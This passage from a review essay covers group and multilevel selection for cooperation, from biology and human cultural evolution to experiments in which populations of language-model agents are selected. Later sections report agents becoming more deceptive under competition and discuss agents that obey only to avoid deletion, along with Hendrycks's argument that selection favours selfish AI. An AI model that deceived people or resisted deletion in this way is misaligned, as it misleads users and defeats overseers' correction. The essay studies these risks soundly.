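Adding cooperators also doesn't always raise a group's score. If a group needs a certain amount of investment to succeed, further contributions are wasted once enough agents have contributed. *Beneficial laggards* models such groups and finds that multilevel selection can maintain a stable mixture of cooperators and free riders.

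### How many groups?

Evolution usually has to work with selection at both levels. Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, modelled a population in which agents play a game within their own group and leave offspring there. A group that reaches its maximum size, n, may split in two, and another group then disappears so that the number of groups, m, stays constant. Defectors reproduce faster than cooperators inside a mixed group, but cooperative groups grow and split faster. Selection favours cooperators if

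b/c > 1 + n/m

With ten groups of up to ten agents, the benefit must be more than twice the cost. With two such groups, the formula gives a threshold of six times the cost.

The formula assumes weak selection, rare splitting, no migration and large n and m, so it is unreliable for two groups. One cooperator's descendants take over in two steps. They first fill their own group, where selection lowers their chances in proportion to c(n − 1) + b. Their group then replaces all the others, where selection raises their chances in proportion to (b − c)(m − 1). The gain exceeds the loss if b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), which requires more than two groups.

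| Arrangement | 1 + n/m | 1 + n/(m − 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 groups of 5 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| 10 groups of 10 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 5 groups of 20 | 5 | 7.67 |
| 2 groups of 10 | 6 | No benefit is enough |

A designer with 100 agents should therefore prefer many small groups to a few large ones. As before, "favours" means only that a single cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant.

The model also assumes that every group competes equally with every other. *The cancellation effect at the group level* finds this simplification throughout existing models of group selection. If cooperative groups compete mostly with their own offshoots, they displace each other, much as related neighbours do. According to *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, this makes costly cooperation harder to evolve but not impossible. In training, the designer can avoid the problem by comparing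 each group with groups from the whole population.

### Muir's hens

Poultry breeders have tried selecting groups. Hens that share a cage may peck one another to death, and farmers trim their beaks to reduce the injuries. Breeding from the most productive hens can make this worse, because a hen may do well at the expense of her cage mates.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an experiment that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. Muir housed the daughters of each sire together in a cage and selected or rejected the family as a whole. Each cage held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*. The mortality figures below are for the second and sixth generations.

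| Yearly measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Egg production rose mostly because survival time doubled. The laying rate rose by less than a third. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

Muir also kept an unselected line in single-bird cages, where 9.1 per cent died in the sixth generation. The selected hens thus survived in shared cages about as well as unselected hens did alone. But this control doesn't show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages by then, so better care might explain part of the change. Care is unlikely to explain all of it, because survival got worse when breeders selected individual hens from the same original population, as Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) recall in *Multilevel selection with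 kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*.

Each of Muir's cages held a family, so he was selecting among groups of relatives. The quail experiment tested how much kinship matters. Muir and his two colleagues kept quail in cages of 16, either with half-siblings and full siblings or with birds from different families. They selected for weight at 43 days and counted a bird that died as weighing nothing. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages but by only 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. The breeders ranked individual birds using their relatives' records, which reflected the whole cage's performance only when relatives lived together. Kinship helps but is not essential, since earlier experiments with flour beetles changed population size by selecting among randomly composed groups.

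Selecting entire families also leads to inbreeding. An AI population filled with copies of one successful group would have little variety left for selection to act on when a new kind of exploiter appeared. For quail, Muir and colleagues estimated that giving the group's performance 20 per cent of the weight would produce nearly the best possible response to selection. A designer could likewise combine group and individual scores, though the right proportions would depend on the task.

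### Norms that spread between human groups

Cultural group selection is the theory that competition between groups with different norms contributed greatly to human cooperation. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich argue in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* that this process is stronger than group selection on genes, because migration and intermarriage quickly make neighbouring groups genetically alike. War has the same effect if the victors take wives from the defeated group or absorb its refugees.

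A norm can survive even when many people join from other groups, if newcomers copy the majority or the group punishes those who break its rules. Punishment can stabilise almost any norm, so different groups may settle on different ones. Selection can then act on the differences between groups, and it need not overcome an advantage to defecting within each group, because rule-breakers already do worse there.

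Better norms can then spread because groups that have them conquer or outlast other groups, because neighbouring groups imitate the norms, or because people move to the groups that have them. The route depends partly on what outsiders can see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of fishing gangs, which could easily copy a neighbour's use of radio after seeing the antennas. Outsiders might not notice a good bookkeeping system, but it could still spread if gangs without one failed.

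Some evidence comes from wars between small societies. Among clans in Highland New Guinea, conflict fairly often ended with the defeated clan breaking up and its members joining other groups. The clan's customs could disappear even though most of its people survived. We can learn little from these cases about which customs helped the winners. The Nuer of southern Sudan are a more informative case. Their bridewealth customs supported larger tribes than the customs of the neighbouring Dinka did, so the Nuer could field more fighters, and they expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

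Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, tested a prediction of the theory among 759 people from nine clans in four Kenyan ethnic groups. People were more willing to cooperate with members of another group if the two groups had similar cultures. This fits the theory, but groups that cooperate for other reasons may also become more alike.

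### Objections to cultural group selection

One objection is that people may not conform enough to keep groups different. Smith finds little experimental evidence of conformity in cooperative games. People more often copy whoever earns the most, which tends to reduce cooperation because the highest earners are often selfish. *Why humans might help strangers* adds that conformist copying undermines helping in some mathematical models. These findings count against versions of the theory that rely on conformity more than versions in which punishment maintains each group's norm, although Smith points out that people do not always follow their norms.

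Other critics think explanations based on individuals are enough. Kin selection explains why relatives help each other, and reciprocity and reputation may explain much of the rest. People also cooperate more or less depending on their circumstances, such as whether they are anonymous or will meet again, so groups in different environments may behave differently without having inherited different norms. Smith argues that people often design norms to suit themselves, and that these norms benefit the group when its members' interests coincide.

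Richerson and colleagues consider indirect reciprocity perhaps the most plausible alternative to group selection, but they argue that it doesn't explain why humans rely on it so much more than other animals do. Language alone doesn't explain the difference, because people can lie about the facts that reputations depend on. For example, members of one Australian foraging band often lied to other bands about their hunting success to avoid sharing meat.

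The process may also be slow. If groups with a better norm multiply 10 per cent faster per generation than other groups, they need about 96 generations to grow from 1 to 99 per cent of all groups, or about 2,400 years at 25 years per generation. Defenders can reply that imitation and migration spread norms faster than conquest or extinction. Slowness matters much less in AI training, where a generation may last minutes.

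Even critics accept that competition between cultures happens. Smith calls some of the evidence irrefutable, because larger and better organised societies have repeatedly displaced smaller ones. Barclay and Krupp (2016), in *The burden of proof for a cultural group selection account*, call the process plausible but say its supporters have not shown that it was the primary cause of any particular trait. For AI design, the human case therefore supports the mechanism better than any claim about how much it contributed to human cooperation.

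### Hostility to outsiders

Competition between groups can reward both cooperation within a group and aggression towards other groups. The earlier condition for harmful individuals also applies to whole groups. If a group gives up a total of C to take H from one of the other m − 1 groups, and keeps none of it, it gains on the average rival when H exceeds C(m − 1). It is therefore easiest to get ahead by harming rivals when there are few groups, or when each group fights one opponent and the winner replaces the loser. Attackers gain even more if they keep what they take.

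Darwin thought that tribes whose members had more "patriotism, fidelity, obedience, courage, and sympathy" would defeat others. These qualities help people cooperate, but they matter in Darwin's argument because they help a tribe win. Cooperation within a group can accompany conflict with outsiders, as it did among the Shoshone of western North America. They kept peace among themselves across a vast region, which let families move freely when food ran short, and could also raise war parties of hundreds to contest bison-hunting land with the Blackfeet.

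Such cases show that cooperative groups fight, but not that competition between groups gave people a lasting dislike of outsiders, since people may fight over land or cattle without any such dislike. Richerson and colleagues also note that travellers in foreign cities face little risk of robbery, even when their possessions are worth a small fortune to local people. In Kenya, willingness to cooperate varied with cultural similarity, so people did not treat all outsiders alike.

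How groups replace one another probably affects which traits spread. Conquest favors groups with military strength, while migration favors groups that treat newcomers well. A designer can copy norms from successful groups without letting the groups attack each other.

### Evolving a shared motive

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) added selection between groups to the training of neural networks. They used two simulated games, each with five players at a time.

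- In Cleanup, agents earned a point for each apple they collected. Waste built up in a separate body of water and stopped apples from growing, so somebody had to leave the apples and clean, for no reward.
- In Harvest, apples grew back faster where other apples remained nearby, and not at all where agents had picked everything. Each agent gained by picking quickly, but the group did better if everyone held back.

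The researchers combined fast learning with slow evolution. During its lifetime, an agent learned by reinforcement to maximise its points plus an internal reward. A very small reward network calculated this internal reward from the points that all five players had recently scored, so an agent could come to be rewarded or penalised for other players' success. Over many episodes, evolution copied and mutated the better reward networks. Only points from the game counted towards fitness, so an agent could not succeed by evolving a high internal reward for doing nothing.

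| Reward network | Choice of partners | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Total near 0 | Total near 400 |
| One per agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| One per agent | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| One for the whole group | Random | Very high | Very high |

In Harvest, agents collect a total of 400 if they all pick as fast as they can. When partners were random, selection based on each agent's own points mostly produced selfish reward networks.

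Assortative matching grouped agents that had recently been about equally cooperative. In Cleanup, the program ranked agents by how much they had cleaned. In Harvest, it ranked them by how far their earnings fell below the average. Matching worked only when combined with a reward network, which gave agents a motive that selection could shape.

Wang and colleagues did not consider it a general method, because it needs an honest signal of how cooperative each agent is, which agents in such games normally can't access. The Harvest measure, for example, can count a clumsy agent as cooperative, because clumsy agents also earn less than average.

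The alternative was to keep reward networks in a separate population. In each episode, all five players used the same reward network, but each had its own policy network, which chose its actions. The researchers copied policy networks according to each player's points and reward networks according to the group's total. Because everyone in a group had the same motive, players with a selfish motive could not take advantage of players with a generous one. Agents therefore cooperated without choosing their partners, and did as well as agents with a hand-designed motive.

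The evolved motives differed between games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find others' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, agents seemed to need a more complex motive, perhaps to stop them from taking too much. A designer might not have guessed this difference in advance.

The result relied on favourable conditions. Agents knew one another's rewards exactly, and Wang and colleagues suggested that later work add noise and deception. Members of a group also never met an agent with a different reward network, so there was no selection pressure for the shared motive to resist exploitation by selfish strangers. An agent that simply values others' points might keep cleaning for a player that never helps.

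Later research has studied shared rules in other ways, as in the 2020 experiment with taboo berries that Leibo also worked on. For language-model agents, the nearest equivalent of a shared reward network would be a single prompt shared by a whole group and copied according to the group's total reward.

### Whose earnings count?

A group's score can rise because its members produce more or because they take more from others. If agents in Cleanup could push their waste into another group's water, their own apples would grow as well as if they had cleaned it up. Selecting groups by the apples they collect would favour both solutions equally, or the harmful one if it took less time.

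Adding outsiders' earnings to the score doesn't fully solve the problem. The table shows an agent from the group playing the ten-round donation game with an outsider.

| Outsider | Group's agent | Score without outsider | Score with outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | Tit-for-tat | 20 | 40 |
| ALLC | ALLD | 30 | 20 |
| ALLD | Tit-for-tat | −1 | 2 |
| ALLD | ALLC | −10 | 20 |

If the score excludes outsiders, selection favours resisting exploiters but also favours exploiting anyone who is trusting. If the score includes all outsiders, selection favours treating trusting outsiders fairly but also rewards agents for letting exploiters take advantage of them.

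A designer could count the earnings of cooperative outsiders toward the group's score and ignore those of exploiters. Tit-for-tat would then do better than the alternative in both halves of the table. But this works only for outsiders that the designer has included in training and classified correctly. Harm to anyone else would not lower the score.

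## What happens when populations of language models are put under selection?

Theorists usually start a simulation with random strategies or a short list of known ones, but language models already have tendencies from training text full of advice about fairness, revenge and the prisoner's dilemma. Selection then acts on differences between models, between prompts, or between the strategies that one model writes on different occasions. Researchers have tried all three since late 2024, and differences between the games the agents played explain why the results seem to conflict.

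### Twelve donors, ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment of this kind on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer versions have since replaced. Each population had 12 agents running on the same model. Every agent wrote its own strategy, received 10 units and played 12 rounds, alternating between donor and recipient. A donor could give up any number of its units, and the recipient gained twice as many.

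No two agents met more than once, so an agent could benefit from generosity only through its reputation. The donor saw what share of its units the recipient had last given away, what share that gift's receiver had given the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. The richest six agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

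Only the Claude populations grew markedly richer over the generations. Some Gemini populations improved for a while and then crashed, and all five GPT-4o populations declined. In the best run of each model, the average share given away rose by 4.35 per cent per generation for Claude and 1.23 per cent for Gemini, and fell by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o.

Even Claude failed in two of its five runs. First-generation agents gave away an average of 44 and 47 per cent of their units in those two runs, and 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population slides into defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold. That would fit the theory of reciprocity, in which tit-for-tat can spread only if it starts with a minimum share of the population. But with only five runs, the two failures would be the two least generous starts one time in ten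 even if initial generosity had no influence.

Claude's strategies also became more elaborate. One from the tenth generation began by giving 62 per cent. After that it gave an average of the donations it could see, weighted mostly towards the recipient's own, plus 19 percentage points, up to 89 per cent. It gave a smaller share to a recipient that had given less than 24 per cent, though never below 25 per cent.

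If all agents followed this rule exactly, they would soon be giving each other 89 per cent. The table shows how a single agent would do among them if it always gave some other share. It leaves out the rule's small random and late-game adjustments.

| The agent gives | Donors give it | Its final resources (others = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 56 |
| 24% | 59% | 110 |
| 64% | 89% | 122 |
| 89% | 89% | 100 |

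The rule defeats outright defectors, but the extra 19 points make it lenient towards stingy agents. An agent that gives 64 per cent can still receive 89 per cent and finish 22 per cent richer than the rest. Selection in such a population should reduce generosity, yet generosity rose in the successful Claude runs.

Mutation bias may be part of the reason. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous. Some of what looks like selection may therefore come from the copying term in the Price equation. There is also some sign of selection, which favoured the more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run but only two of the best GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes suggest separating the two effects by comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population, but they leave that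 test to later work.

The agents also needed a fairly long record of behaviour. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents. A longer record lets a donor distinguish a justified refusal from a selfish one, as the theory of reputation requires. It also shows the donor what other agents usually give, and the experiment does not show which use mattered.

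In another version, donors could spend units to take away twice as many from the recipient. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65 per cent and Claude agents in 0.06 per cent. Gemini populations became much poorer, GPT-4o populations changed little, and Claude populations grew richer on average. The Claude rate amounts to only a handful of punishments across all five runs, so the punishments themselves cannot explain the gain. The threat of punishment may have been enough, as it was for people in long games, or the gain may be due to chance, since results varied widely between Claude runs in both versions.

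### 512 users who copy one another

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* studies larger groups and newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies with a collective attitude and 512 with a selfish one, and turned them into programs. The simulation has 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, whose assistants run programs from the matching set. After at least four games, each user compares scores with another user chosen at random and may copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying follows the same formula as in Nowak's 2026 simulations, with the strength of selection, β, set to 1. Scores run from 0 (the lowest possible) to 1 (the highest), so the chance of copying is 50 per cent when the two users tie and 73 per cent when the other user has the largest possible lead. Selection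 is therefore weak, but it continues for 2,000 generations. In each generation, a user's model and attitude also each have a 0.25 per cent chance of changing at random.

The assistants play one of three games for 20 rounds. They see only how many players cooperated in the previous round, not which ones.

- In the public goods game, contributions double and all players share them equally.
- In the collective-risk game, everyone earns 2 if at least half the group contributes to preventing a disaster. Those who don't contribute keep 1 more.
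- In the common-pool game, players harvest a resource that lasts only if enough of them hold back.

The table gives averages over 100 runs. Welfare is 100 per cent when a group earns the highest total possible and 0 when it earns the lowest.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 4: welfare | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Groups of 4: users with a collective attitude | 40% | 18% | 56% |
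| Groups of 64: welfare | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Groups of 64: users with a collective attitude | 11% | 9% | 19% |

The 23 per cent for collective risk is lower than the 24 per cent that a group of 64 scores when nobody ever contributes. Such a group scores above zero because the lowest total in that game comes from missing the target by one contributor.

The incentive to defect is stronger in a large group. In the public goods game, a player gets back half of each unit it contributes in a group of four, but only 3 per cent in a group of 64. The paper also points to selection between groups as a reason small groups favour cooperation. If half the users have a collective attitude, about one in 16 random groups of four contains only such users, while a group of 64 practically never does. But random grouping cannot by itself sustain unconditional cooperators when users choose whom to copy by individual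 score. A likelier reason is that many of the programs respond to the number of cooperators. In a group of four, one more cooperator may keep the others cooperating and so earn back what it gives up.

Collective strategies failed in the collective-risk game partly because they cooperated too much. In a group of four, two contributors are enough to prevent the disaster, and the group then earns 10 per round. If all four contribute, it earns only 8, because the extra two contributions achieve nothing. One player could then stop contributing, gain 1 and harm nobody. The models' collective strategies cooperated in 70 to 91 per cent of the situations tested, so selfish strategies could often gain this way. As selfish strategies multiply, the group eventually has too few contributors to prevent the disaster.

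The models wrote no new strategies between generations, which rules out the kind of mutation bias that Vallinder and Hughes suspected. It also limited selection to six combinations of model and attitude, so no better response to defectors could emerge. Changing the strength of selection altered the figures, but larger groups still had a higher risk of a poor outcome.

### Why did cooperation survive among 12 agents?

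A study from May 2026 seems to contradict these results. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each population began with four agents of each attitude, all using strategies from the same model. Agents with higher payoffs left more copies until a single attitude had taken over. The table shows the share of 500 runs that each attitude won when the prompt described the game in plain game-theoretic terms.

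| | Aggressive | Cooperative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 49% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 42% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 53% | 45% |

With two other styles of prompt included, cooperative agents won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. This is weak evidence that they have an advantage over neutral agents. In the runs shown here, the two strategies cooperated with each other in at least 94 per cent of rounds, so they scored nearly the same, and which one won depended largely on drift. There is firmer evidence that aggressive agents did poorly, since they began as a third of the population and never won more than 27 per cent of runs.

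A change in the models cannot explain why Zúñiga Bolívar's study found more cooperation than the public goods study, because both studies used GPT-5.4 Mini. The model's strategies produced the fewest aggressive takeovers in Zúñiga Bolívar's population, but its selfish strategies made up 65 per cent of the population in the public goods game with groups of 64.

The difference between the games is a better explanation. Zúñiga Bolívar's agents met in pairs for 1,000 rounds, so a program could identify the defector and had hundreds of chances to respond. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies scored 1.08 per round against its cooperative ones, while two cooperative strategies playing each other scored 3 each. In a group of 64, a program that has only a head count can't single out the defector, so it hurts everyone when it stops cooperating.

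The two studies also measured different things. Zúñiga Bolívar added no mutants and ended each run once one attitude had taken over, so the results show which attitude wins a single contest, but not whether the winners would later drift towards naivety and let defectors back in. The conditions also favoured cooperation. When 10 per cent of moves went wrong at random, aggressive agents won more often in all 12 combinations. When they also began with eight of the 12 places, they won between 52 and 77 per cent of runs.

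Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size explains the disagreement. Size alone probably does not explain it, because a small population usually favours agents that get ahead at their rivals' expense. That should have made cooperation harder among 12 agents than among 512. The 512 users also achieved much higher welfare when they played in groups of four.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) varied population size while keeping groups at six players. Each player started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed less than 120 in total, everyone lost their remaining units with a given probability. Five models played in mixed groups, and the researchers used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread by imitation.

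When all six members of a population played in the same group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its partners. Within a group, a player who contributes less keeps more, even if its low contribution ruins the whole group. With a 90 per cent risk of loss, the models that selection favoured reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for models chosen at random.

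In a population of 30, selection at moderate and high risk instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always contributed its exact fair share. This switch occurred in populations of as few as seven or eight agents. A larger population can therefore help cooperation while larger groups damage it, and a designer can set population size and group size separately. The winning model depended, though, on the strength of selection and on which other models were available.

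Selecting whole groups is another option. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but remained prosocial under group selection.

### Sensitivity to wording

The experiment by Huynh and colleagues also shows how much such results can depend on a few words in the prompt. Their prompt hinted twice that players should split the target equally. When they deleted both hints, Qwen3-235B's average contribution in games among its own copies rose from 18.4 to 34.7 of its 40 units. Selection had favoured this model because it contributed so little. The researchers calculated selection only for the original prompt, so selection might have favoured another model under a slightly different one.

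A model may also seem to have a cooperative motive because its goal is unclear. Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk of loss and giving therefore helped nobody. In this situation, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 18 units when the prompt was neutrally worded, but 0.3 when the prompt added that only its own final payoff mattered. This objection is weaker against Vallinder and Hughes, whose prompt told agents to maximise their units.

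The models may be too familiar with the games. The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game appear throughout the academic literature, and Vallinder and Hughes point out that some models' training data may contain more about a particular game than other models' data does. A difference between models could then reflect what they learned about that game rather than how they would treat partners in other settings.

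One of Zúñiga Bolívar's prompts disguised the prisoner's dilemma as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. With this prompt, aggressive agents won more often for all four models, and their share of wins rose from 2 to 24 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This fits the idea that familiarity with the game encourages cooperation. But aggressive agents also won more often when the game was undisguised and the models criticised and rewrote their own strategies, so familiarity is at most part of the explanation.

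Even the choice of model that translates strategies into code can change the outcome. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a follow-up with four Chinese models, used GPT-5.4 Mini to turn every model's written strategies into programs. Cooperative agents won most often in six of twelve combinations, and in nine of twelve when a robustness check used a different model for the translation. Many of these contests were near-ties between cooperative and neutral agents, so small changes could reverse them. Aggressive agents took less than a third of wins in every combination, as in the earlier study.

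Running the simulation 500 times does not remove this uncertainty, because the May study drew on only one set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt. Repeating the contest does not show what strategies the model would have written on another occasion. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* is less affected because it used 512 strategies for each model, attitude and game.

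### Traits that nobody selected for

A scoring rule can change behaviour that it does not measure. Accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent in the market where Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for longer output. An agent received 100 currency units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid 1 unit per token (a piece of text about the length of a short word). The first agents used 309 tokens per answer on average. At that rate, an agent lost 209 units a round and used up its starting balance of 1,000 in the fifth.

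Average use fell to 160 tokens as agents with terse prompts replaced the bankrupt ones. One evolved prompt included the instruction "Silence is mandatory". But the model needed to write out its working to solve the problems correctly, so agents that wrote less also made more mistakes.

Biologists call characteristics that change together in this way correlated traits. The Price equation shows how selection on one moves the other. Let t be the number of tokens an agent uses and a its accuracy, and suppose that each token lowers fitness by s. The effect of selection on accuracy is then

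Cov(f, a) = −s Cov(t, a)

Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. The covariance on the right is therefore positive, and accuracy falls even though the payment rule doesn't depend on it.

The control without selection, in which accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, estimates the equation's other term, which is the change caused by copying itself. If that rise was more than chance, selection for short answers had to overcome a mutation bias in the opposite direction. About half of the rise in accuracy in the market that fined wrong answers also occurred without selection, so selection may not explain all of it. The populations that Vallinder and Hughes studied could also have changed without selection, and their study had no control to test for this.

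Selection for short answers also reduced variety quickly. In eight of ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control.

Penalizing long outputs could also affect cooperation. Checking a partner's record and reasoning about it takes more tokens than agreeing to help, so selection for brevity might leave agents that are easy to exploit. But it might also increase cooperation, since some models cooperated less when they reasoned at length. Pilgrim and colleagues used arithmetic problems, not a social dilemma, so their results do not show which effect to expect.

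Two related experiments found dishonesty under competition, but neither applied selection to a population. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each message, 20 simulated readers voted, and they trained the model on the version most readers preferred. This method selects among messages, but it produces one retrained model rather than competing lineages of agents.

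Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the prompts told the models to remain truthful. One model's posts beat those of its untrained version in 57.5 per cent of comparisons, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. The other model's posts contained less disinformation after training, so greater appeal does not always make posts less truthful. For both models, most posts still contained no detected disinformation. The simulated readers never asked for falsehoods, so the increase may be another case of correlated traits.

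Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had agents compete for contracts by describing their abilities to a client that could not verify them. At the start, with prompts that did not mention deception, agents told at least one falsehood in 84 to 94 per cent of single-round sessions. Each agent then reviewed a session and rewrote its own instructions. In the version of the experiment that allowed deception, this rewriting raised the share of contracts won by Alibaba's Qwen model from 12 to 56 per cent, and its bids became more deceptive.

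The paper's experiment did not test its claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy. Each agent revised its instructions once, no agent copied a more successful one, and the researchers did not check whether a few honest agents could invade a population of liars. The result shows that individual agents can learn to deceive more effectively. Selection might well spread the deceptive strategies they learn, but only if clients kept choosing liars after discovering the deception.

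### Cooperation that spreads by argument

Behaviour can also spread between agents without any selection. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two five-agent teams each vote on whether to cooperate. Each team earns 3 if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. They trained a small model on another model's arguments for cooperation and placed one such "seed" agent on a team with four untrained agents. The rate of cooperation rose from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent.

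The seed achieved this mainly by persuasion. When it could announce its vote but not argue, cooperation reached only 38 per cent. Agents were not copied, and none were kept or removed based on a score, so this is transmission without selection. It is much faster than waiting for cooperative agents to outcompete others, and it also worked on models from other developers.

But the seed's arguments may make a team exploitable. The researchers kept only training examples in which an agent chose to cooperate regardless of how the other team behaved, and removed those that relied on retaliation. A team that follows the seed's advice against a determined defector loses 6 in an ordinary round and 60 in the last, when the payoffs are ten times as large. If a designer then copied the highest-scoring teams, selection would remove the cooperation that the seed had spread.

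## Would selected cooperation extend to humans and to new situations?

An agent that cooperated throughout training can still fail people in two ways. It may have cooperated only because cooperating benefited it, and may stop when that is no longer true. Or it may cooperate reliably with other AI agents but treat humans as outsiders.

### The same score from different motives

Imagine two agents in the repeated donation game, with c = 1. One, a calculator, helps only if it expects help in return. With a partner that reciprocates, it cooperates when the chance of another round, w, exceeds c/b. The other, a carer, values its partner's gain half as much as its own, so it helps whenever b/2 exceeds c.

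| Situation | Benefit b | w | Calculator | Carer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | 0.9 | Helps | Helps |
| A single meeting | 3 | 0 | Refuses | Helps |
| A long relationship with a smaller benefit | 1.5 | 0.9 | Helps | Refuses |

If every partner in training reciprocates and every game resembles the first row, both agents score 20 and selection cannot favor either. Which one the designer gets then depends on drift or mutation bias. The third row shows that caring about others does not guarantee cooperation either, since limited concern for them can achieve less than a good reason to cooperate.

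Adding exploiters to the population would break the tie in the calculator's favour. Against an unconditional defector, the calculator stops helping after the first round, as tit-for-tat does, while a simple carer keeps helping. Carers survive such training only if they also learn to withhold help from partners that abuse it. Training with exploiters therefore makes agents harder to exploit but no kinder, and it may select against unconditional kindness.

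To tell the two apart, a designer has to test them in situations where their motives would make them act differently, such as a meeting that both players know is their last. The test fails if the agent recognises it, because an agent can also benefit from behaving well in a test.

### The lesson of human evolution

Selection favoured human genes that left more copies of themselves, yet people do not generally want copies of their genes. They want food, sex, company and the happiness of their children, and many use contraception. An appetite for sugar that once kept people alive now makes some people ill. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 article, describes such wants as intermediate goals that selection shaped to serve reproduction.

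Selection can evidently produce cooperative motives that persist where they no longer bring an advantage, since people tip waiters in restaurants they will never revisit. But nobody chose those motives, and they came with jealousy and favouritism towards relatives. A designer who uses selection to train agents should expect them to pursue some stand-in for the score, and cannot tell which one from the score alone.

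Researchers disagree about how far the comparison applies to machines. Ngo relied on it when he forecast that a long training process would instil motives that a short one afterwards would hardly change. *Instrumental succession* stresses that humans evolved whereas people engineer AI systems, and warns that much speculation wrongly assumes machines will behave like organisms. The philosopher Maarten Boudry goes further in *What Does AI Want?* (2026). He argues that evolved creatures have drives that hold in every context, including self-preservation. In his view, the "goal" of a present-day AI system is a narrow target that depends on its task, and a language model wants nothing when nobody is prompting it.

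Part of the answer depends on the training method. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights that produce an agent's behaviour, whereas evolution could adjust only genes, which build a brain that then learns for decades on its own. Ordinary AI training therefore allows finer control than evolution did. Some of that control is lost with population-level selection, because a total score shows which agent did well but not which of its motives contributed to its success. The human analogy therefore fits population-level selection better than most machine learning.

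Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who observes that AI development selects parameters, architectures and training procedures, not whole systems that face pressure to survive. Boudry's argument is weaker here because a designer who deletes low-scoring agents and copies the rest creates that pressure. Boudry accepts that natural selection in the wild might produce agents with drives of their own after millions of rounds. How many rounds a designed population would need is an open question.

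### Obeying in order to survive

Readers of *Multi-agent safety* saw the same difficulty in Ngo's plan to train obedience. One commenter imagined a simulation that kills disobedient agents. It might select agents that follow instructions because they want to live, and those agents would lose their reason to obey once they left the simulation and no longer feared death. Another commenter objected that agents might learn obedience only as a means to ends they already had, but did not think this problem was unique to Ngo's proposal.

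Ngo conceded the second commenter's point. He noted that, besides relying on early training, trainers can write instructions that go directly against what the agents previously wanted, which is much harder to do in a job such as running a company. For example, an agent that gives up its food when told to is probably not obeying to get food.

This remedy works less well against a desire to survive. If trainers order an agent to let itself be deleted, and would also delete it for refusing, an agent that wants to survive gains nothing by refusing, so its compliance is little evidence of its motive. Trainers can tell the two motives apart only if the agent believes that refusing might save it. They must also keep a copy of any agent that complies, or selection will remove the trait they were looking for.

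### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

Even an agent that values cooperation for its own sake may value it only among its own kind. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that selection would push AI systems this way. He pointed out that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Competing companies and armies will keep the agents that get results. An agent that will never break the law has fewer options than one that merely avoids getting caught, so he expects the second to do better in general. He calls such agents selfish because they spread at the expense of others, whatever they intend.

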